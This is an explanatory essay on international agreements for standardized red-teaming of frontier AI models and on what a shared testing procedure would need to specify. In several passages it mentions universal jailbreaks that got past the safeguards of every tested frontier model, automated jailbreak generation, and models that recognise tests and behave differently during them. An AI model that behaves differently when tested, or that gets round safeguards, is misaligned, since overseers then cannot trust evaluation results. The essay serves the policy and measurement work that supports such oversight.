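# International agreements on standardized red-teaming of frontier AI models and whether they can be enforced

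## What is red-teaming, and what would it mean to standardize it?

Red-teaming is adversarial testing in which people or programs try to make an AI model fail, cause harm or reveal a dangerous ability, so that its developer can fix the weakness before somebody exploits it. International promises about such testing mostly concern frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A model stops being a frontier model once enough stronger ones appear, even if it has not changed.

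According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), the term "red-teaming" comes from the Prussian army's war games of the early nineteenth century, in which red stood for the enemy. It entered computer security in the 1980s, by the same account, when the US National Security Agency used "red teams" to probe classified systems.

A widely copied US definition describes AI red-teaming as a structured search for a system's "flaws and vulnerabilities", which testers often carry out under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation. The definition appears in both *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, and the 2023 US executive order on AI, which *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes at greater length. The order lists flaws such as discriminatory outputs,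 unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse.

Organisations define red-teaming differently. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reserves the term for evaluation by a third party, which would exclude a developer's own team. Majumdar and colleagues want it to cover the whole life of a system, starting with whether it should be built at all. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, criticises public exercises for narrowing the term to typing clever prompts, which some experts consider closer to stress-testing software than to red-teaming in the computer-security sense. Two governments could therefore both promise red-teaming but mean different activities.

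### Three ways to examine the same model

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, draws the most useful distinctions between tests. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published in December 2024, classifies tests by what they are meant to find out.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers help it perform at its best. This help is called elicitation, and it uses prompts, tools and repeated attempts to draw out the model's full ability. Much of the work goes into the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. The Forum places these evaluations before the developer adds safeguards, because their purpose is to find the upper limit of what could go wrong. Safeguard testing comes afterwards and checks whether the safeguards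 hold against a determined user. In open-ended exploration, testers have no set target and look for problems wherever they think they might find them.

Suppose a company uses a frontier model to build a mathematics tutor for schools, with a rule that the tutor gives hints but never finished answers. For a capability evaluation, the testers switch the rule off, give the model a calculator, allow several attempts at each problem and count how many of 200 exam questions it can solve. If it can solve none, the rule makes little difference. For safeguard testing, they switch the rule back on, pose as pupils who want their homework done for them, and record how often the tutor gives a finished answer and how much effort that takes. For exploration, they let a few teachers use the tutor for a week without a checklist. One teacher notices that it accepts a wrong answer if the pupil insists. Another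 finds that its hints in Turkish contradict its hints in English. Neither fault involves the rule, and either could do more damage in a classroom than a leaked solution.

In the Forum's scheme, red-teaming is a method that a tester can use for more than one of these purposes. Its distinguishing feature is its adversarial stance, and the Forum rates it highly for exploring new risks. In practice, the activities inform each other. Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) describes how Microsoft tested GPT-4 for its Bing chat product. More than 20 specialists first explored the raw model without any protections from Microsoft. Later, during Bing chat's development, more than 50 specialists attacked the application in weekly rounds, with protections built in and a list of risks from the earlier testing. They still found risks that were not on the list, and Microsoft used the examples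 as starting points for larger, repeatable measurements.

### Who tests, and when

Developers do much of this work themselves. They have the fullest access to the model, but also the most to lose from a bad result. Some bring in individual experts or a specialist firm. OpenAI, for example, began recruiting outsiders for GPT-4 in August 2022, and brought in 41 researchers and professionals from fields ranging from nuclear risk to education. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence, notes that outside teams often struggle with limited access but can notice things that insiders miss.

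Government institutes are the third kind of tester. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to pre-release testing by CAISI and UK AISI. CAISI, which had been renamed CAISSI by October 2026, is the US government's AI testing centre at NIST, and UK AISI is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the reason was that testing for national security risks needs expertise that only such institutes and their partner agencies have. A company cannot easily judge whether a model's answer about weapons would tell a hostile state anything new.

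Testing can begin while the model is still being developed. OpenAI's experts saw early versions of GPT-4 and worked on unfinished protections. Most public attention goes to the weeks before release, when a finding can still delay a launch. But results become outdated, and the Forum advises developers to repeat safeguard testing whenever they train the model further, give it a new tool or build it into a larger system. All three commonly happen after release.

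### Three meanings of "standardized"

In the Forum's 2023 paper, Anthropic described red-teaming as "presently more art than science" and said it wanted a repeatable process that would let people compare models. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still reports this problem, citing an earlier comparison with computer security which found that red-teaming of generative AI remains fragmented and lacks standardized methods. But people who call for standardization can want quite different things.

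Standardizing red-teaming could mean having every team follow **the same steps**: agree on the risks in scope, plan, test, document, and report. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are drafting such a standard, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, whose scope includes terminology, planning and executing a red-teaming assessment, and procedures for documenting and reporting findings. Shared steps keep a team from skipping something important, but they do not make all teams equally skilled.

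They may want results measured by **the same yardstick**, which is much harder. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the result the tester wanted. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a model with a rate of 40 per cent can be called safer than one with a rate of 65 per cent only if both numbers estimate the same thing. The testers need the same criteria for success, the same mix of goals and the same conditions of attack, and whoever judges the answers has to apply the criteria accurately. The paper compares this to medicine, where nobody would set two-year survival under a new treatment against three-year survival under the old one. For the school tutor, a tester who counts a success when any one of fifty attempts works will report a much higher rate than a tester who allows one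 attempt.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which brings together nine countries and the European Union, has partly answered what standardization would mean. Its best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, separates how testers score a model's outputs from how they obtain them. Scoring should always be comparable, but prompts and settings can differ between models, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look weaker than it is. The guide covers automated tests, mostly of capability, and excludes safeguard and red-team testing, so the Network has worked out this principle for an easier case than red-teaming.

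Standardization may also mean using **the same form of report**. Each team tests as it likes but reports the same details afterwards: which version of the model it had, for how long, whether protections were on, and what it found. This is the least ambitious kind of standardization. Results differ as much as before, but readers can see why.

### From guideline to treaty

Any of these could appear in documents of very different force.

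| Form | Who adopts it | Who has to follow it | What a breach can bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | An agency, expert network or industry group | Nobody | Criticism |
| Technical standard | A standards body, by agreement among its members | Nobody, until a law or contract requires it | Loss of a certificate or contract that depends on it |
| Political declaration | Governments, sometimes with companies | The signatories, as a matter of political honour | Embarrassment and pressure |
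| Law | A legislature | Everyone within its scope and territory | Fines, orders, court cases |
| Treaty | States, usually by signature and ratification | The states that join; companies generally through national law | Whatever remedies the treaty provides, which may be few |

The Network's guide is a guideline, setting out what evaluators "should" do. A full International Standard takes more agreement, since ISO (2026) requires approval from at least 75 per cent of the member bodies that vote on a draft. Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems* reports on a companion draft, Part 8, which covers benchmarking and red-teaming, and on a plenary meeting for more than 35 national bodies, including those of rivals such as the United States and China. The red-teaming draft, Part 7, is intended to be a Technical Specification, which has a lower status than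 a full International Standard, and its scope refers to "guidance" and "recommendations". A developer could ignore it without breaking any rule. The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 is a political declaration, two rows below the guideline in the table, and no court can enforce it.

The order of the rows roughly indicates legal force, but not precision. A treaty could oblige its members to ensure "appropriate testing" and let each of them decide what that means. A short law could make pages of detailed procedure compulsory by naming a technical standard. Assessing any agreement on red-teaming therefore means asking both how strongly it binds and how exactly it describes the red-teaming required.

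### Does a standard test defeat the purpose?

If a test is fixed and published, a developer can train a model against the listed attacks, and the model then passes while remaining just as weak against everything else. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, says a result is useful only if a pass reflects real safety and not merely "having learned to pass". Models also increasingly recognise some tasks as tests and behave differently in them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A familiar test is presumably easier for them to recognise.

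The same report says red-teaming's main advantage over benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, is that testers can adapt it to a particular system. A rigid procedure loses that advantage. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) uses an example from medicine to warn of what can follow. Clinical trials that left out women were sound on their own terms, and the failures stayed hidden until someone looked beyond the people the trials had covered. The paper says the harms that current AI testing misses are mainly in languages other than English and in non-Western settings. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) finds that current red-teaming favours risks that are easy to measure, fit regulatory compliance or have caused public controversy.

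How much a fixed list of prompts can establish depends on how rare the harm is, and Kaur's formula makes this exact. Suppose a tester sends 520 prompts, the size of one public benchmark, to find out whether a model misbehaves once in 100 prompts or only once in 200. The worse model would pass without misbehaving about 0.5 per cent of the time and the better one about 7 per cent, so a pass is good evidence that the model is the better one. If the harm is ten times rarer in both cases, the worse model passes 59 per cent of the time and the better one 77 per cent, so a pass is almost no evidence. A team that adapts its attacks can do far better. If its campaign would succeed against nine in ten dangerous models and only one in ten safe ones, a single failed campaign provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 fixed prompts without misbehaviour at the rarer rates. These success rates are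 illustrative, and Kaur did not measure them in any real team. A free-form red team that would break safe and dangerous models equally often provides no evidence of safety when it fails.

So the objection is strong for rare and grave harms and weak for common ones, where a fixed list does its job.

The usual reply is to standardize the process and the reporting but not the attacks. For the school tutor, a standard could require five teachers to test it for two weeks, keep a complete log and report in a common format, without specifying what they type. The ISO/IEC draft covers broadly these matters. Fixed tests can still serve as a minimum, provided that testers keep some questions private, as the Network's guide suggests for benchmarks, and add new ones when exploratory testing reveals new problems.

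I think the reply succeeds, at a price.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates from teams that attack freely are not comparable, because the teams work under different conditions. If so, a regulator cannot use those rates to set a single pass mark. A prescribed process can also become a formality, and Majumdar and colleagues warn of a "performative exercise" in which nobody tracks the findings and fixes the faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low, particularly if the team had limited access or resources. A common report form can at least require a team that finds nothing to state how long it looked and what access it had.

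## What have governments and companies agreed so far?

Between October 2023 and November 2026, governments and AI companies adopted seven international texts relevant to testing frontier models. None is legally binding. Only three mention red-teaming by name, and the firmest promise to do it was made in 2024, two and a half years before the Paris Declaration.

### From Hiroshima to New Delhi

The G7 governments published the first of these texts, the Hiroshima code of conduct, on 30 October 2023, after a process that Japan began during its G7 presidency. It lists eleven actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The first is to look for risks throughout a system's life through internal and independent external testing, using methods such as red-teaming. Another is to publish the results of the red-teaming they relied on to decide that a system was ready to leave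 development. The code is voluntary, and each government can apply it in its own way.

In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a reporting framework to find out what developers were doing about the code. Participating developers fill in a questionnaire, which includes a question about how they test their systems, and the OECD publishes the answers. The code is the only one of the seven texts with a regular reporting channel of this kind, but the channel relies on developers describing themselves. A company can answer the testing question by reporting how many hours its testers worked and which version of the model they had, but it can also answer with two paragraphs about its commitment to safety.

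Two days after the G7 published its code, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in England. The signatories agreed that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for its safety, which includes safety testing, but they did not mention red-teaming. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with several leading companies that governments should take part in testing new models before and after release. This agreement was more practical than the declaration, but neither specified how models would be tested.

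At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few more joined later. Before the next summit, each company was to publish a safety framework that defined which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The companies also committed to a list of current best practices, including internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats. This is the firmest promise of red-teaming in any of the texts, because it specifies who must do it, requires outside testers as well as the company's own, and identifies the kind of danger they should look for. It does not specify how long the outside testers should have, what access they should get or who should choose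 them, so a company could claim to have kept it after hiring one consultant for a few hours.

On the same day, ten countries and the European Union issued the Seoul Statement of Intent, about cooperation between their public testing bodies. They intended to make these bodies' work compatible, share information about models where appropriate, and exchange evaluations or create them jointly. The statement has no clause on red-teaming, but it led to the Network.

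The next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, shifted from an exclusive focus on safety to "action", meaning the adoption of AI, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by the Washington think tank CSIS. The AI Action Summit statement called for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", as quoted by DW (2025). In its paragraph on trust and safety, the signatories praised Bletchley and Seoul and wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there", which added nothing to those commitments. According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), 58 countries signed, including China, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission.

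The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that the American vice president, JD Vance, had told delegates that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. His speech is the best available guide to the US government's reasons, which it had not formally explained when HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* appeared. A British government spokesperson raised nearly the opposite objection, that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The refusals made little difference to red-teaming, because the declaration contained no promise to test anything. However, the two governments had set up the first AI safety institutes, and they rejected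 a text that more than fifty other governments accepted.

Both returned at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where more than 80 countries and organisations, again including China, endorsed a voluntary declaration. It deals mainly with access to AI and its benefits, and the closest it comes to testing is a plan for a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. A group of companies separately promised to improve evaluations in more languages and local settings. That addresses a real gap, but the promise is about evaluation in general and sets no method for adversarial tests.

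### The Network

The United States convened the Network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, when the Network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had joined since the Seoul Statement of Intent, while Germany and Italy, which had signed the statement, did not have seats of their own. China has never been a member.

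The Network is a forum where public testing bodies compare methods. It is not based on a treaty and has no authority over developers or its own members. Members have run joint tests and published guidance for evaluators, and each decides what to do with the results.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. Its two most prominent members had already made similar changes at home. The British institute had replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, and the American one had become a centre for standards and innovation. The Network's new name describes its technical work and leaves out its political purpose. That probably makes it easier for a US administration hostile to regulation to remain a member, since governments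 can agree on how to measure a model's ability while disagreeing about what to do with the results. Nothing in the Network's stated task obliges anyone to act on a bad result.

### What the signatories promised in Paris

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. The French presidency (Élysée) published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) sets out the same commitments in full. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that, according to the French presidency, this was the first declaration to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. Companies had already made joint commitments in Seoul, so the declaration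 was less new than this suggests. Unusually, though, heads of government and chief executives put their names to the same document.

The first of its three commitments matters most for standardization. Policy makers, researchers and developers agree to build on existing frameworks and establish a common one for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Common technical standards, tools and methodologies "would" support it. The priorities are dangerous misuse, particularly in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risks of growing autonomy, including loss of control. The parties have not agreed on the framework's contents or said who will write it. They recognise the role the Network "can play" in making methods and results more comparable, but give it no mandate.

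The signatories then promise to make the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations public "in a standardized format to ensure comparability". This is the most concrete promise about standardization in any of the seven texts. But it covers only the format of the report, and readers will learn from it that one team had two days and another had two months only if the format requires teams to report the time spent. Nobody has yet published the format or said which details it must include.

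The word "non-sensitive" could exclude many findings, and the declaration does not define it or specify who decides what qualifies. Developers and governments have the most reason to keep findings about cyber attacks and weapons secret, and the common framework is supposed to concentrate on those same findings. A public collection built on this promise might therefore consist mostly of findings for which comparison matters least. Governments could still exchange sensitive findings among themselves, but the promise of a standardized format does not cover those.

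The signatories also commit to creating a "publicly accessible shared repository" that "could encompass red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk-assessment, stress-test results." Most of the declaration's claim to standardize red-teaming rests on that list, but the word "could" leaves open whether the repository will contain any red-teaming protocols. Even if it does, nobody has to use them. Ten developers could deposit ten incompatible protocols and go on testing as before. Outsiders could still compare the protocols, which would be useful to anyone trying to write a common one.

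The Paris Declaration mentions red-teaming once more, in the section on developers, who "recognize the importance" of internal governance that mandates, among other things, "rigorous internal red-teaming", though elsewhere they "commit". The declaration is weaker on this point than the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised both internal and external red-teaming, although its signatories cite those commitments with approval in the opening paragraphs.

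The declaration's clause on independent evaluation has an unusual number of qualifiers. Developers commit to support the evaluation of their models by "qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The declaration leaves open who judges what is appropriate. The reference to existing practices may be the most important qualifier. A developer that already gives an outside firm a week with each new model can keep its word without changing anything, and one that has never let an outsider in can argue that this is its existing practice.

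News coverage left out much of this. ABC Color reported that developers had promised to facilitate the evaluation of their models by qualified independent experts, but didn't mention the conditions. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, was more accurate, writing that the firms had agreed to permit "some independent testing".

The vagueness was a choice, because the drafters could evidently write an unqualified commitment when the parties wanted one. In the same section, developers commit, without the qualifier "where appropriate," to implement mechanisms for shutting down model operations within their control, including during training and internal use.

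A more demanding sentence, which precedes both, commits the signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", under the oversight of national authorities and with independent third-party evaluation. The standards are those that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. Where a country's authorities have done neither, signatories have nothing to comply with, and so no obligation to submit to outside testing. The commitment could gain force as national law develops.

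Under the third commitment, the parties want to agree on how to classify incidents and to share timely information about serious ones, and they will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Policy makers also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. This could indirectly help red-teaming, because an employee who knows that a test was a formality could report it confidentially.

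The declaration contains no timetable, budget, secretariat, sanction or review date, whereas the Seoul commitments gave companies until the next summit to publish their frameworks. Even the commitment to verification is uncertain. The French and Dutch versions list "risk management and verification" among the areas where the parties want immediate results, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits "and verification". The difference has no legal effect, because the word is in the introduction and no later clause explains who would verify what. It suggests, though, that the governments published the text before settling on a final version.

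Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA considers the declaration toothless, and points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* that he did not object to the contents but that they would never work without regulators to follow them up. The two criticisms point to different remedies, both missing from the declaration, and adding one would not supply the other. A shared limit would establish which test result should stop a release, while a regulator could ask to see that result.

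### Who signed, who attended and who stayed away

The published lists differ. The Canadian list names six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

The three extra names matter because the United Kingdom coordinates the Network and has one of its most experienced testing institutes. The Dutch list may contain a mistake. Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) names the leaders who took part in the meeting, and with France as host, their countries are exactly the nine on the Dutch list. An official could have copied the attendance list by accident. But the compiler used another source at least for the companies, because the Dutch list includes Cohere, Domyn and Synthesia, which are not among the seven companies that the French presidency listed as taking part, and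 omits Sakana AI, which is.

Other evidence is mixed. Global News includes Japan among the first governments to endorse the text. Stanciuc, writing some hours after the Dutch government published its list, still counts six states, and so does ABC Color's *Carney pide coordinación internacional ante los ciberataques con herramientas de IA* (2026) on 2 December, though news reports often repeat an early figure. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) confirms that Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined the call but does not mention a signature. Downing Street released this account about two hours before the French presidency posted the English declaration, so the omission is only weak evidence that the United Kingdom did not sign. Six signatures are certain and Japan's is likely. The Dutch list is the only evidence for those of the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone. The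 simplest explanation for the different counts may be that some governments signed later, since the Canadian version describes the declaration as open to new endorsements.

Nine companies appear on both lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI appears only on the Canadian list. The Canadian list also includes four civil-society signatories, among them SaferAI and LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's research organisation.

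The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attended, but the United States did not sign. China did not sign either. The United Nations and the OECD sent representatives. The European Union, which has its own law on frontier models, is not on the French list of participants. Google and Meta did not sign, and xAI is not listed as a participant or a signatory. Of the sixteen companies that first signed the Seoul commitments, only five signed in Paris: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

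The signatories also include few of the Network's members. Two of the ten, Canada and France, are certain signatories, and the Dutch list would raise the number to four. The declaration relies on the Network to make test results comparable, although most of the Network's members have not endorsed it. Members can still do the technical work under their own arrangements, but a common format agreed among the Paris signatories would not automatically bind the testing bodies in Washington, Seoul or Singapore.

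It is uncertain how closely even the participants agree. Libnanews (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for more exchange between countries on risk assessment and stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. If that account is accurate, Japan, one of the likelier additional signatories, wants to cooperate on assessing risk without a single set of rules.

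### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier models, have opened talks with each other on AI. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The two governments planned their next exchange for November at the latest.

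An incident channel is for use after something has gone wrong, whereas red-teaming is meant to find faults beforehand. Neither the channel nor the dialogue is an agreement to test models, let alone to test them in the same way. The channel could still help if both governments told each other which failures had caused real incidents. Each could then add those failures to its own tests without revealing its methods. This would be modest coordination, but the governments are unlikely to give each other access to their best models.

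Canada and Britain are meanwhile looking for a larger forum. El Balad's *كندا* reports that on 1 December Burnham announced he had asked UK AISI to work with industry on new international standards and to offer its expertise to other countries. He also wants independent experts to be able to test the most advanced models, and plans to make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a text adopted there would cover the largest absentees from Paris, but adoption is not assured. According to ABC Color, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, welcomed the plan and acknowledged a day later that the US administration takes a different position, while American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic support such initiatives. He considered the next six months essential for finding out whether the main AI powers can agree on safety measures.

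### Does any of the texts prescribe a procedure?

A red-teaming procedure would have to be detailed enough for two unconnected teams to do recognisably the same job. At a minimum, it would specify who tests, what access they get, how much effort they spend, what counts as a successful attack and what they report afterwards. The table shows which of these each text covers, and in how much detail.

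| Text | Date | Parties | What it says on red-teaming | Legal force | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct | 30 October 2023 | G7 governments, for developers | Gives it as an example of a testing method and asks for published results | Voluntary | Developers' own reports to the OECD, since 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Nothing by name; supports safety testing | Political declaration | None |
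| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats | Voluntary | Safety frameworks that companies publish themselves |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Nothing by name; supports shared evaluations | Political declaration | None |
| Paris summit statement | 11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Nothing; notes earlier voluntary commitments | Political declaration | None |
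| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations | Nothing by name; plans shared tools and benchmarks | Political declaration | None |
| Paris Declaration | 9 November 2026 | Six or nine states, nine or ten companies, civil-society groups | Recognises the importance of internal red-teaming; a repository "could" include protocols | Political declaration | Publication of non-sensitive findings, with no date |

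No agreement in the table settles all five matters, and none specifies the amount of effort or what counts as success. The Seoul commitments come closest to settling who tests, because they require people from inside and outside the company. For reporting, the Hiroshima code has a working questionnaire, and the Paris signatories have promised a format that could be stricter. Even a procedure that combined outside testers from Seoul, publication from Hiroshima and comparability from Paris would leave each team to choose its own access, effort and criteria, and the three texts do not have the same parties.

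Heads of government do not usually write test methods, and a declaration that fixed the number of attack attempts would be out of date within months. They normally agree on the aim and leave the details to a technical body. The Paris Declaration falls short of this because its signatories mention a suitable body but do not instruct it, and they promise a framework without setting a date for the first draft.

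## What would a shared red-teaming procedure have to specify?

Whoever drafts the framework that the Paris signatories promised will have to make roughly ten decisions about the test itself and one about where it takes place. Most of these decisions arise in every kind of red-teaming, but they are clearest in safeguard testing, because the testers have a definite barrier to get past.

### The harm, the model and the access

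A shared procedure must first specify which harm testers are looking for and who might cause it. Help with a cyberattack could mean polishing a fraudulent email or planning an intrusion into a hospital's network. If one team tests whether a model helps with the email and another tests whether it helps with the intrusion, they could correctly report opposite results on the same model.

The assumed attacker matters as much as the harm. A paid specialist would carry on for months after a beginner with a free account had given up. The attacker's skill also affects which answers count as help, since an explanation that a professional knows by heart could give a beginner most of what they need. Drafters would have to revisit their choice of attacker often. UK AISI found that in 2023 the best models could do cyber tasks suited to somebody with less than a year's experience. By 2025 they had started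 to complete tasks that typically need more than ten years. A procedure written in 2023 to test only for help to beginners could have missed, two years later, that the models could help experts too.

A product's name is not enough to identify the model tested, because developers update models without renaming them and hosting companies may run the same model in a compressed form that performs worse. In a July 2026 guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advised evaluators to record the version, provider and settings, and to investigate if their results differ substantially from published scores. They should also state whether the safeguards were on or off, and why. Without such a rule, a developer could submit a version with stricter filters than its customers will get.

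A safeguard test needs two copies of the model, one with safeguards and one without. If a tester gets past the filters and receives a useless answer, the tester needs the copy without safeguards to tell whether the safeguards made the answer worse or the model couldn't have given a better one.

Testers' access can range from an ordinary customer account to the developer's own documents on how its safeguards work. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes voluntary work in 2025 in which Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI and CAISI deep access to their systems to evaluate their safeguards. Testers with that much access usually find more in the same time, but their results do not show how long an outsider would need. If testers use ordinary accounts, the developer may suspend them for sending suspicious requests. Suspension is itself a safeguard,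 so exempting testers leaves it out of the test, but without an exemption the test may end soon after it starts. A procedure could have the developer keep the accounts open and record when it would have suspended them.

If the procedure does not specify what access testers get, the developer decides. UK AISI cannot legally compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Even a willing company may not be free to share. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The institute has since gained access to the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The procedure can require testers to report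 any access they requested but did not get, though a technical document cannot give anyone a right to test.

### Effort, skill and elicitation

A shared procedure has to fix the effort budget, which is the time, attempts, computing power and expertise a tester may use. According to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, UK AISI's red teams found "universal jailbreaks", methods that get past the safeguards on a wide range of requests, in every frontier model they tested. Some newer models took far more time and expertise to break. If every model breaks eventually, how much work it took is far more useful to know than whether a team succeeded. AISI also reported in 2026 that raising the usual limits on the computing power an AI agent may use during a test changed both its measured ability and how fast frontier models appeared to improve.

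Hours are a poor measure of effort unless the testers are equally skilled. A procedure could require a minimum number of years in the profession, but experience in breaking into computer networks does not guarantee skill at getting round a language model's filters. It could instead require every team to first attack the same older model, whose weaknesses the organiser already knows, and report how many it finds. Medical laboratories do something similar when they analyse samples whose contents the organiser already knows. Some skills, such as the national security expertise of government institutes, will remain unequal whatever the drafters do.

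The procedure would have to set rules for testers' independence as well as their skill. Developers have the most to lose from a bad result, and an outside firm hoping for another contract is under a weaker form of the same pressure. Drafters can reduce that pressure by fixing the fee in advance, requiring testers to declare their interests, and letting them publish their conclusions without the developer's consent. If the procedure only requires testers to be "independent", a firm that earns most of its income from one developer could qualify.

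Testers then have to get the best out of the model, which is called elicitation. The Network treats this as an experiment and recommends dividing the test items into groups. Testers explore with a few items, usually two to five, and refine their prompts and settings on 70 to 80 per cent. They keep the remaining 20 to 30 per cent unseen for the final result. The guide applies this division to capability tests, but it would suit safeguard tests too, because it shows whether an attack works in general or only on the requests the team practised with. Without it, one team could declare a model broken after spending two weeks perfecting its wording for a single request, while another could declare the same model safe after trying only the default settings.

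### What counts as success, and when to stop

Counting refusals can mislead in both directions, because a model may agree to help and then produce nothing usable, or refuse at first and give way after twenty minutes of conversation. In a paper of 13 November 2026, covered in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops. It would be better to grade answers by what the assumed attacker could do with them. Graders need a written scale for this, with examples of each grade, or one team will count every answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack while another counts only a complete plan.

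Experts who can apply such a scale are expensive, so testers often have a language model do the grading. The Network advises them to compare the model's grades with human grades on a representative sample and to keep a log of its judgements. They may also use several judges and measure how often these agree. The procedure should also specify who appoints the graders. A developer's employee has a reason to grade a borderline answer as harmless, while a tester who spent days obtaining it may prefer to see it graded as dangerous. Graders who work for neither the developer nor the tester, and do not know which attack produced which answer, avoid both problems.

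A stopping rule prevents either side from ending the test when the result suits it. If a team may stop at its first success, the developer learns about only one weakness. A team allowed to continue until it succeeds will probably succeed eventually. UK AISI has published optstop, a tool for automated tests that continues testing where results are still uncertain and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. This approach is harder to apply to human testers. The simplest rule for them is to use the whole budget and record the hour of each success, so that readers learn how soon the first weakness appeared and how many followed. The parties have to settle these rules in advance. The Network's guide describes preregistration as having the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, reviewed and approved before evaluators start setting up the model.

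### Retesting and reporting

The procedure has to specify how to check a developer's fix for a weakness. Repeating the old attack is quick, but it shows only that this attack no longer works, and a small variation might still work. The procedure therefore has to reserve some hours for new attempts on the repaired version. It also has to specify whether these are made by the same team, which knows where to look, or by a new team, which has no stake in the first team's ideas.

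A result can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which made any earlier result based only on manual attempts weaker evidence. Setting an expiry date for each result, perhaps after six months, would address this more reliably than requiring a retest after "significant" changes to the model.

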